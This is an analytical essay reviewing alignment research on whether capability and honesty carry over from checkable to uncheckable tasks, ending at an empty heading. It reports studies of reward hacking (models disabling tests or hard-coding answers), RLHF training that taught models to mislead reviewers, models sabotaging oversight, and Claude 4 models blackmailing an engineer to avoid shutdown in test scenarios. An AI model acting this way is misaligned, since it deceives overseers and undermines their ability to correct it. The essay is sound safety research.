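Harris and colleagues cite probes as evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. But a probe can track truth on familiar statements and something else on new ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In some early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes were almost perfect on these statements but misclassified nearly all negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe would do this if it tracked whether the city and the country belonged together. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

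The number comparisons have a similar weakness. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Presumably it had learned to check whether the first number was bigger, which gives the right answer for every "larger than" statement.

Probes also did worse when the model had to work something out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and sums with up to three operations. A few such steps made probes generalise much less well, even though the model could place every city in the right country. Burns, Ye and colleagues had pointed out that CCS requires a model to actually evaluate a statement, not just be able to. A model that could find a fault in a million-line program by running tests for a day may not represent whether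 the fault exists after only reading the code, in which case no probe could extract that information.

Even when a probe finds the truth in a model's activations, the model may not be using it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in a model's activations that separated true from false across many kinds of statement. Pushing the activations along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along directions specific to one kind of statement increased it. So "the model knows" could mean that the answer is somewhere in its activations, that the model uses it, or that some prompt would get the model to give it, and evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

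### Could better methods close the gap?

The same study gives some reason for hope, because Ying and colleagues found a general truth direction that narrower training had missed. Probes trained on any one of facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert, and ranked those lies correctly only about 55% of the time. But a single probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on every kind, including sycophantic lies.

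*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports similar gains from more varied training data. Training a probe on three datasets instead of one improved its performance on new datasets by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models, but hardly helped in the much older GPT-2.

Both results required correct labels for every kind of statement in the training set. Ying and colleagues could label the sycophantic lies because they had the model's original answers for comparison. The company might be able to label flattery in short programs in a similar way, but it can't label a fault that nobody knows how to recognise.

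Researchers can still make the tests harder, for instance by training models to give planted false answers and checking whether a method recovers the true ones. They could also try untested improvements, such as richer consistency checks and a rough first set of labels to rebalance the training data. A commenter under Shrivastava and colleagues' post argued that a method could be well worth using where a 90% solution helps, if it solved 90% of the problem on a range of realistic tests, including new ones built by other people, and didn't seem to rely on some difference between the tests and reality.

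That seems right for applications where people can tolerate some failures. It is harder to defend where one failure could be a disaster, because a method may do well on every known distraction and still fail on a new one. Canavan and colleagues also didn't test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. They warn that failures could go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to reveal a mistake.

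## Do skill and honesty carry over together to work nobody checks?

Training the company's model on short programs could give it both skill and honesty that carry over to long ones. Skill is the ability to write long programs well. Honesty here means doing what the customer asked and describing the result truthfully, including its faults. An accuracy score doesn't separate the two, because a model can get a question wrong through ignorance or because it has learned to say what a grader will accept.

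Customers complain if skill doesn't carry over, because the long programs break. If skill carries over but honesty doesn't, the programs run and the demonstration goes well, but the model doesn't report the faults, so nobody hears about them.

### From checked mathematics to unchecked conversation

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt against a known answer or a set of tests. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the improvements carry over to work that no program can check.

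Copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, trained with the same method on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, exam-style questions from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from a check on the final answer or from a reward model that never saw the right answers. To score conversation, another AI model compared each copy's replies with those of older GPT-4 models and picked the better ones.

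| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answers checked | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects, answers checked | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
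| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Yin and colleagues emphasise how far the copies trained on questions with checked answers fell short in conversation. Training on more of these questions doesn't seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many, scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the two chat tests.

Training on checked mathematics alone still produced a large gain. It raised the Arena-Hard score from the untrained model's 26.5% to 64.2%, compared with 79.4% for the copy trained on chat requests. Mathematics therefore recovered 71% of the gap between those two models on Arena-Hard, and 45% on AlpacaEval. Some of this gain could come from a base model simply learning to answer requests, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because a copy fine-tuned on 5,000 ordinary chat conversations scored only 12.6% on Arena-Hard, lower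 than the untrained model.

Skill also carried over in the other direction. The copy trained on chat requests did about as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, and 1,000 chat requests were enough for most of that gain, which again looks like elicitation. Reinforcement learning seems to draw out existing ability across a wide range of work. We can learn little from this experiment about whether a skill that a model first acquires on checked tasks would spread as widely.

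The chat scores also need some caution because the replies were graded by AI models rather than people, mainly by Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older open model. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the copies again, their order stayed the same, but chat training's lead over checked mathematics on Arena-Hard shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7. Differences in length and formatting didn't explain the lead. But a reward model that has learned what people like may well give high scores to the same kinds of replies as an AI judge does, which would give the copy trained on its scores an advantage.

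Neither judge could verify whether a long reply was true or its advice sound, so a copy could have scored well by becoming more convincing without becoming more capable. The tests also used single replies to chat requests, which are very different from research judgement or any other work that takes days. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that models trained on writing without a reliable check tend to produce text that is fluent but poor.

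### Training that teaches persuasion

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to separate being right from seeming right. They trained models on tasks with known answers, using rewards that imitated human judgement, and then had people judge the results.

In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. It learned from either a general reward model, based on people's preferences between chatbots, or one based on people's judgements of such arguments. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed its two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because reviewers in a pilot study had relied mostly on a few simple tests of their own. Forty-five people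 then judged answers and programs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

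True accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The models had become better at defending wrong answers by inventing statistics, picking out misleading passages and arguing more consistently. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on testing them instead. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, but many of the wrong ones still passed the three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, which the model had never seen. The ability to satisfy a weak check therefore carried over to new checks by new people.

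In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct. Accuracy rose, and the wrong answers misled people much less often.

The question-answering results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the models picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

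Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the general reward model the full story, switched to a newer base model and had it reason in writing first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance but no longer fell. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did no human study.

Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real reviewers don't have time to check long documents. That fairly describes a hard task, but the paper doesn't mention the missing text. It also presents the set-up as ordinary practice, although ordinary developers would try to give their model enough information to answer the question.

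Together, the two studies suggest that training teaches a model to persuade when neither it nor the grader can find the right answer, and to be accurate when both can. The company's case falls between these, because its model may be able to tell whether a long program works when its reviewers can't. The programming result comes closest to that case. It is also harder to dismiss, because the model saw about two-thirds of the programming problems in full, though a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

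### When cheating spreads

Automatic checks can also teach a model to pass a test without doing the task, for instance by editing the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the model then cheats only on tasks of that kind, developers can fix those tasks. The problem is much worse if the model learns to aim for passing checks instead of doing tasks.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle where they could tell cheating from honest success exactly. The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target. It gets two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and it can edit both. The model is rewarded for passing the test, and the experimenters check the arithmetic separately.

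They first fine-tuned models on 15,599 worked examples from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Following common practice, they kept every example that passed the test, including the cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the total. Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, several more did, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles. Some models stopped using correct methods they had already learned.

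Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the models the HumanEval coding problems and showed them up to three of the test cases for each. Among solutions that passed the visible cases, they measured the share that had copied in the expected answers or returned a fixed value. That share rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for a version specialised in code. A small AI model classified the solutions, and its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

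On the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to disable the test. Copying in answers is a different trick, so Khalifa and colleagues think the models learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. That seems reasonable, but the two tasks are similar, since both involve code and visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues say it is an open question whether the habit spreads beyond code.

Several other experiments have looked further afield:

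- EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes 26 kinds of faulty test. After training on some kinds, GPT-OSS models cheated more on the others whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.
- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini. The one with a weak grader learned to cheat, and during training it became more deceptive about its use of tools and more likely to sabotage oversight. The one with a strong grader became less so on both measures.
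- *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that small models that had learned to cheat passed the habit on to stronger ones through shared code, memory and written plans.

According to Khalifa and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. When researchers tried to reproduce this in open models, the models reliably learned to cheat on coding tasks, but the wider misbehaviour varied a lot between runs and tests in one set of experiments and hardly appeared in another. There is therefore much stronger evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks than that it spreads to a model's general conduct.

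Cheating is fairly easy to prevent where people can detect it. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever cheated during the reinforcement learning that followed, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Penalising cheats during reinforcement learning also helped, cutting the HumanEval figure from 38% to 15%. Telling the model in the prompt not to touch the tests worked badly. The stricter wording stopped the cheating, but it also stopped the model from solving any puzzles.

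So the company should check its short programs for cheats before training on them, because any kind it misses may also turn up in the long programs. Keeping every program that passed review wouldn't be enough, since successful cheats pass review too.

### Teaching Claude why

If bad habits can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned them, perhaps good ones can too. In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads company emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out.

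The researchers attributed the misbehaviour to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the dilemmas had the model acting on its own with software tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs behaving badly, because the situation was unlike anything in its safety training. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the test gave the AI in the story a different name.

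Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing a colleague for crimes. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues then generated new examples in which the AI also talked through the ethics of its choice, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

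Training on another data set gave the same result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and that data looked much less like the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

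The model trained on advice did best on a separate automated audit covering many other sorts of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues say in their summary that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't. Such training does more harm than good for safety if it hides a problem that is still there.

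Training on documents also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably, none of them about blackmail. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that training used tasks about avoiding harm.

These are the best results so far for honesty and good conduct carrying over to distant cases. However, the researchers tried many versions of their data while watching the blackmail score, so that score probably looks somewhat better than it should, and the separate audit is better evidence. Automated tests can also miss bad behaviour if the model detects that it is being tested. The biggest limit for this question is that the test cases were unfamiliar but easy to judge. Anyone reading the transcript can see that blackmail is wrong, but a reviewer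 of a million-line program might not be able to tell that the model had done anything wrong.

Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That fits the weak results from training on test-like dilemmas and suggests that the advice data may be an exception.

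### Does ability generalise further than alignment?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that an AI's abilities will at some point begin to work far outside its training, but that its good behaviour won't carry over with them. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn" and expects it to come just when good behaviour matters most. He compares it to human intelligence, which got people to the moon even though evolution never selected them for building rockets.

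His reason is that very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, so training on almost anything tends to make a system more generally capable. Nothing similar moves its goals towards what people want, because accurate thinking is useful for any goal. For example, running a program corrects a system's false belief about whether the program will crash, even when no person is looking, but a habit of pleasing reviewers gets corrected only if a reviewer notices it.

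Soares also thinks that growing ability will undo earlier safety training. An AI may have learned to let people switch it off, but as it becomes more capable, it can work out that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goals.

His main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and gave them hunger and sexual desire. Those drives worked well enough while nobody understood reproduction. When people came to understand it, they kept their old desires and invented contraception rather than trying to leave as many descendants as possible.

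The best answer to this is that knowing what people want is itself an ability. A model that predicts human writing, or works for human customers, has to learn what people mean by honesty and which shortcuts would make them angry. More capable models should know this better, for the same reasons that they know more physics. If training ties a model's behaviour to that knowledge, its behaviour should improve as its understanding does, including in situations nobody trained it on. On this view, the evolution analogy fails in an important way, because a base model already has concepts of honesty and helpfulness before fine-tuning starts, while our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness for evolution to attach a desire to.

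Soares anticipated part of this reply. He expects models to get good at answering moral questions but doesn't find this reassuring, because a model can know what people want without being motivated by it. Similarly, people who learn about reproductive fitness still enjoy food for its own sake.

Both sides can therefore accept that the model will have the knowledge. They disagree about whether training teaches it to act on that knowledge or on something that only matched it on the training tasks, and so about whether it learns to tell the truth or to imitate its supervisor. Much of the evidence doesn't help to answer this. Both sides would predict that skill spreads from mathematics to conversation and that a model can recite its constitution. The persuasion experiments don't help either, because their rewards favoured persuasive answers, and nobody doubts that a model can learn what its training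 rewards.

The spread of cheating is more informative. It counts against the idea that training creates only shallow habits, which gives some reason to hope that honesty can spread too. But it also fits Soares's claim that nothing in general ability favours honesty, because the same models could become honest or dishonest depending on about one example in a hundred.

The weak results from training on test-like dilemmas support Soares's view, since the good behaviour didn't extend far beyond the training cases. So does the experiment by Baines and colleagues, whose models still endorsed the charter in conversation after they had mostly stopped following it when choosing ships. Those models had the right concept but didn't act on it. Kutasov and colleagues found a milder version of this in a model trained on the constitution, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when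 asked what it itself thinks.

The advice data is the best evidence for the reply. Explaining to someone else why they shouldn't cheat is very different from refraining from blackmail when acting alone, and the most obvious thing the two have in common is the ethical reasoning. In the experiments with documents, models that gave better answers to open questions about the constitution also tended to blackmail less often, as we would expect if understanding was shaping behaviour. This doesn't establish that it was, since more training data could have improved both.

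None of this evidence tests the sharp left turn itself, because it all comes from models that haven't gone through it, if it happens at all. Soares admits that sceptics of his view may stay sceptical until it's too late. He says he could change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without the turn, but he expects to recognise those levels only when he sees them, so it's hard to say whether today's much more capable models count against him. None of these experiments followed skill and honesty in the same model as its work got harder to check, which would be a fairer test.

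## Why has so little research measured this directly?

Nobody seems to have published the full experiment that the argument about skill and honesty lacks, though separate studies have covered parts of it. Researchers would train a model only on tasks whose labels people can trust, then test it on tasks where those people's judgement fails. They would mark the results using correct answers that the supervisors never had, and check the model's honesty as well as its accuracy.

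| Study | Trained only on labels people could trust | Tested where the supervisor was unreliable | Measured conduct as well as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues, school and college questions | Yes | By assumption only, since no supervisor tried to mark the college questions | No |
| Burns and colleagues, weak supervisors (main experiments) | No | Yes | No |
| Wen, Zhong and colleagues, persuasion | No | Yes | Yes |
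| Kutasov and colleagues, ethical dilemmas | Yes | No | Yes |

In the talk on scaling human feedback, Leike said the most extreme way to rely on generalisation is to collect plenty of feedback on tasks people can judge and hope the model also does well on tasks they cannot. Leike expected many listeners to be sceptical, and had been sceptical too, but wanted researchers to run the experiment anyway.

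Some simpler conditions also went untested until recently. In early 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried label-free methods on unbalanced training data and on questions with no definite answer, and they knew of no earlier work on either.

### A small research area

Kordi and colleagues call research on transfer between difficulty levels, or easy-to-hard generalisation, a fast-growing area, but most of its experiments measure accuracy on exam questions, mathematics or code.

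The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual list of research programmes, estimates that the equivalent of 2–20 full-time researchers work on the neighbouring problem of learning from weak supervisors, known as weak-to-strong generalisation. It counts four papers on the topic. By comparison, it estimates that 10–100 people work on monitoring models' written reasoning, with 17 papers, and 100–200 on reverse-engineering networks, with 33 papers.

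The paper count is too low, because the review's entry leaves out work such as Jeon and colleagues' 2025 paper on weak labels under distribution shift. The headcount may also leave out academics who study the subject as ordinary machine learning. But some of the few researchers it includes probably work mainly on how to check answers, since two of the four listed papers have "oversight" in their titles and a third is about debate between models.

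### What became of OpenAI's programme

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023. That December, Burns and colleagues announced their weak-to-strong experiments, released code so others could repeat them, and launched a $10 million grants programme.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received close to that much. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned. OpenAI then dissolved the team and put cofounder John Schulman in charge of the research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024). By August, Schulman had also left, and Fortune listed Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among the other departures. Counting Leike, at least four of the eight authors named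 in OpenAI's announcement had left within nine months of it.

OpenAI ran the grants in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to a comment under the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, Schmidt provided at least half of the money. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes grants of $100,000 to $2 million for academic labs, nonprofits and individuals, and a one-year fellowship worth $150,000 for graduate students. The topics included interpretability, scalable oversight, honesty and adversarial robustness as well as weak-to-strong generalisation, so the $10 million was not all for this question. It helped pay for at least one central study, since Sun and colleagues acknowledge a grant for their work on graders trained on easy mathematics.

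### Funding in 2026

Alignment research has much more money now. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. In 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded up to $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution.

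Resolution's founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how networks learn. Resolution wants principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in situations people control, such as training and tests, will carry over to situations they can't easily control. This aim is very close to the company's question about its long programs. Resolution hopes to have 40–80 staff within two years. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant will also support work on scalable oversight, game theory and other subjects, and much of the programme is theory.

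AISI launched another large fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with over £15 million. On 20 February 2026 the British government announced new partners and the first grants. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

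The most relevant of the three projects in that announcement is Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's work at Stanford on making training more predictable. They will test whether a new training procedure can steer a network towards complicated but aligned solutions instead of simpler, misaligned ones. This bears on whether a network learns a rule for telling the truth or one for imitation, since it may learn whichever is simpler. AISI originally planned to open a second round in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

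Other funds give the question little or no priority. The AI companies' joint safety fund awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects, but its calls for proposals were on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. *Grantmaking*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists one relevant grant. It went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who will use weak-to-strong generalisation to explain the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess and Go.

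A general shortage of money therefore explains less than it did in 2024. Resolution thinks the available money is now hard to spend partly because too few experienced researchers can found teams, and admits that its own recruiting may make this shortage worse.

### Missing answers and expensive marks

The best-documented obstacle is that nobody can score a model on a task they can't judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) concludes that generalisation to such a task can't be measured directly, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, makes the same point about weak-to-strong generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with research on making models more capable, where developers train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again.

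Researchers plausibly prefer questions with a score to improve, but this is an inference. Existing scores also make some research possible. Kordi and colleagues, for example, copied results for thousands of models from a public leaderboard because running the models themselves would have cost too much. Such a leaderboard needs an answer key, so it can't provide results for work that nobody can mark.

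Researchers can simulate tasks that people can't check by withholding answers they already have, so a lack of answers can't be the only reason so little research has measured this directly. These experiments are expensive, though, because they need tasks that are too hard for the supervisor but that someone else can still mark.

Suppose researchers want to find out whether a change in training raises the share of honest reports from 75% to 80%. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm), they need about 1,100 reports from each version of the model. If three experts each spend an hour on every report, the checking takes 6,600 hours, or $660,000 at $100 an hour. A million-line program would take far longer than an hour to check. Multiple-choice questions cost almost nothing to mark once they have an answer key, which may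 be one reason most of the evidence comes from them, but they show little about whether a model reports its own faults.

Paying more doesn't always produce trustworthy marks either. Experts couldn't agree on many of the solutions collected for Zheng and colleagues' mathematics benchmark, and Bowkis and colleagues expect disagreement on research judgements too. The supply of qualified markers also shrinks as models improve. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting in July, mentions benchmarks on which models already outperform the expert markers.

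### Secret training data and rival definitions

Outsiders usually can't see what data a leading model was pretrained on, so they can't rule out that it memorised an answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledged this about their own results. Even unlabelled data can contain a lot of human guidance, as *Position* (2026) points out for computer vision.

Secrecy doesn't prevent research altogether. Some models, including the Pythia and OLMo models that Yao and colleagues used, have public training data, and researchers can write new questions. But those models are much weaker than the best ones, and if the new questions are hard, researchers again have to pay experts to mark the answers. It is well documented that secrecy weakens the conclusions of existing studies, but we can only guess whether it has stopped anyone from starting a new one.

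Researchers also define difficulty differently. Of the six studies that Kordi and colleagues compare, including their own, two use human ratings, two use models' performance, and two use both. The results conflict, and researchers can't simply pool them because the human and model rankings are often only weakly related. This probably explains the lack of a dependable answer better than it explains the small number of studies, since disagreement tends to attract researchers. The ratings also mostly describe how hard a question is to answer, while the company needs to know how hard an answer is to check.

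### What the laboratories gain

AI companies have the models, computing power and training data to run the missing experiment more easily than anyone else. But they may gain more from making further tasks checkable than from running it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on another model's judgements instead of correct answers. This worked on tasks without labels, but rewards based on correct answers did better wherever those were available. Long training on judgements alone led to reward hacking, though stopping early or adding a few correct answers could limit it. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports a lasting gap between models trained on their own checks and models trained with correct answers. The gap appeared on both easy and hard logic puzzles, and was larger on open-ended problems.

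A company that learns to check a new kind of task gets a better and safer product, whereas measuring what its model does without checks may give it only a warning. Companies are investing in checks. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, OpenAI has its code-review model examine every proposed change to its internal code. More than 80% of developers' reactions were positive, which measures approval rather than how many faults the model missed.

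The idea that these incentives have held back direct measurement is still an inference, and there is evidence against a simple version of it. OpenAI ran the original weak-to-strong experiments, and Anthropic used nine copies of Claude to search for better methods. Resolution says that most safety research at the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", but it objects that most of those bets are purely empirical, so it mainly argues for more theory. OpenAI's broken promise of computing power is better evidence that it gave this work a low priority, although that affected everything the Superalignment team did.

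### Would scalable oversight make the question unnecessary?

Perhaps researchers are right to work on other problems. If scalable oversight could turn every hard task into easy ones, nobody would need to know how a model behaves on tasks that people can't check.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can do this for the tasks that matter most, such as deciding whether a new model is safe. Breaking a judgement into parts often leaves some that still require judgement, such as how well a result from a small model applies to a large one. This would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

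Researchers also have to put the parts back together, which is difficult when the parts share assumptions. If a dishonest model has a 10% chance of passing each of four independent tests, its chance of passing all four is 1 in 10,000. But suppose the tests all rely on one assumption about how models represent lies, and there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false and the model passes every test. Its chance of passing all four is then about 1 in 20, even if its chance of passing each one is still 10%. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to handle this.

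Better oversight would also make generalisation easier to measure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model on an easier task, then use oversight to check whether what it learned carries over to a harder one. They think this might be more efficient than using oversight to train on the harder task directly. So even if oversight improves, developers may still rely on generalisation and want to know how well it works.

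### Can today's models teach us about later ones?

Another objection is that experiments on today's models may be misleading. Burns and colleagues themselves wrote that researchers couldn't yet study the supervision of superhuman models directly, and that later models might imitate human errors more easily. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misconduct in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A method that works on these models could fail on one that does neither.

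Some of the evidence supports this objection. The label-correcting method that Claude's copies developed on small models made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Failures at small scale can also mislead, since the confidence loss slightly hurt students close in size to their supervisors but greatly helped much larger ones.

These results are a good reason not to rely on one experiment with one small model. Measuring is still worthwhile, because researchers discovered the differences only by trying the methods on models of more than one size. Repeating a test on each new generation of models would at least show whether a method was starting to fail, as long as somebody could still mark the answers.

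Measuring this generalisation directly requires access to the strongest models, which independent researchers often lack. Resolution expects that companies may refuse to share their newest models with outside groups that haven't invested heavily in security. Its budget covers small and medium-sized experiments but not large training runs.

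## What experiments would measure this generalisation?

To measure how well a model does on tasks its supervisor can't check, an experimenter must be able to grade the answers in a way the supervisor can't. Researchers have tried or proposed at least five ways to do this.

| Design | How the experimenter knows what is right | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | Experts mark the work after a less able supervisor has finished | Run, mostly to test oversight |
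| Planted rules | The experimenter wrote the wrong rule and can recognise it | Run on small models |
| Planted flaws | The experimenter damaged the work on purpose | Run on code and scientific papers, mostly to test reviewers |
| Truth that arrives later | Events, replications or computer-checked proofs settle the question | Proposed |
| Controlled pretraining | The experimenter chose everything the model has read | Run on puzzles and invented facts, proposed for ordinary text |

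### Hidden answers

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes an experiment called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. In one example, expert programmers fine-tune a model to write short functions. People who can't code then try to get a model to perform as well as the experts' model, which serves as the upper benchmark. They can use other models for help.

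To measure easy-to-hard generalisation, the less able group would label only what it could judge. The company could do this with programs of medium length:

1. Junior programmers mark the programs they feel sure about, most of which will be short.
2. Researchers train the model on those marks alone.
3. The model writes programs that the juniors can't follow but senior engineers can.
4. The seniors, who have given no help until now, mark those programs.

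This isolates the effect of the supervisor's limits, because the same programs are hard for one group and easy for the other.

In the best-known precedent, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that often got such questions wrong. Some questions came from the MMLU exam. Others came from a test called QuALITY and were about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to read.

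| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone. This result is about oversight, since nobody trained the model during the experiment. Bowman and colleagues also relaxed the design by telling participants the right answer after each question. They left out one of the five participants on each task because the design requires people who need help, and that participant did too well without it (on MMLU, 84% against an average of 57% for the others).

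Their data also show a problem with the first step of the company's version. When the participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions, even with the model's help. People who label only what they feel sure about may therefore still get a fair number of labels wrong. An experiment that takes its easy labels from an answer key would not include these errors.

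A newer study, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), applies sandwiching to software. Users without enough development expertise steer a model, and an expert who took no part in the work judges how closely the result matches what the users wanted.

The main weakness of sandwiching is that it needs experts who can do what the supervisor can't. Leike points out that eventually there will be no such experts to hire. Ansh, writing on the forum LessWrong, suggests looking for a subject that is just as difficult but easier to check. For example, designing secure cryptography might stand in for alignment research, because people have put more work into it. But a model that was hiding its intentions could probably tell the two subjects apart and behave well only in the one that people can check.

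### Planted rules

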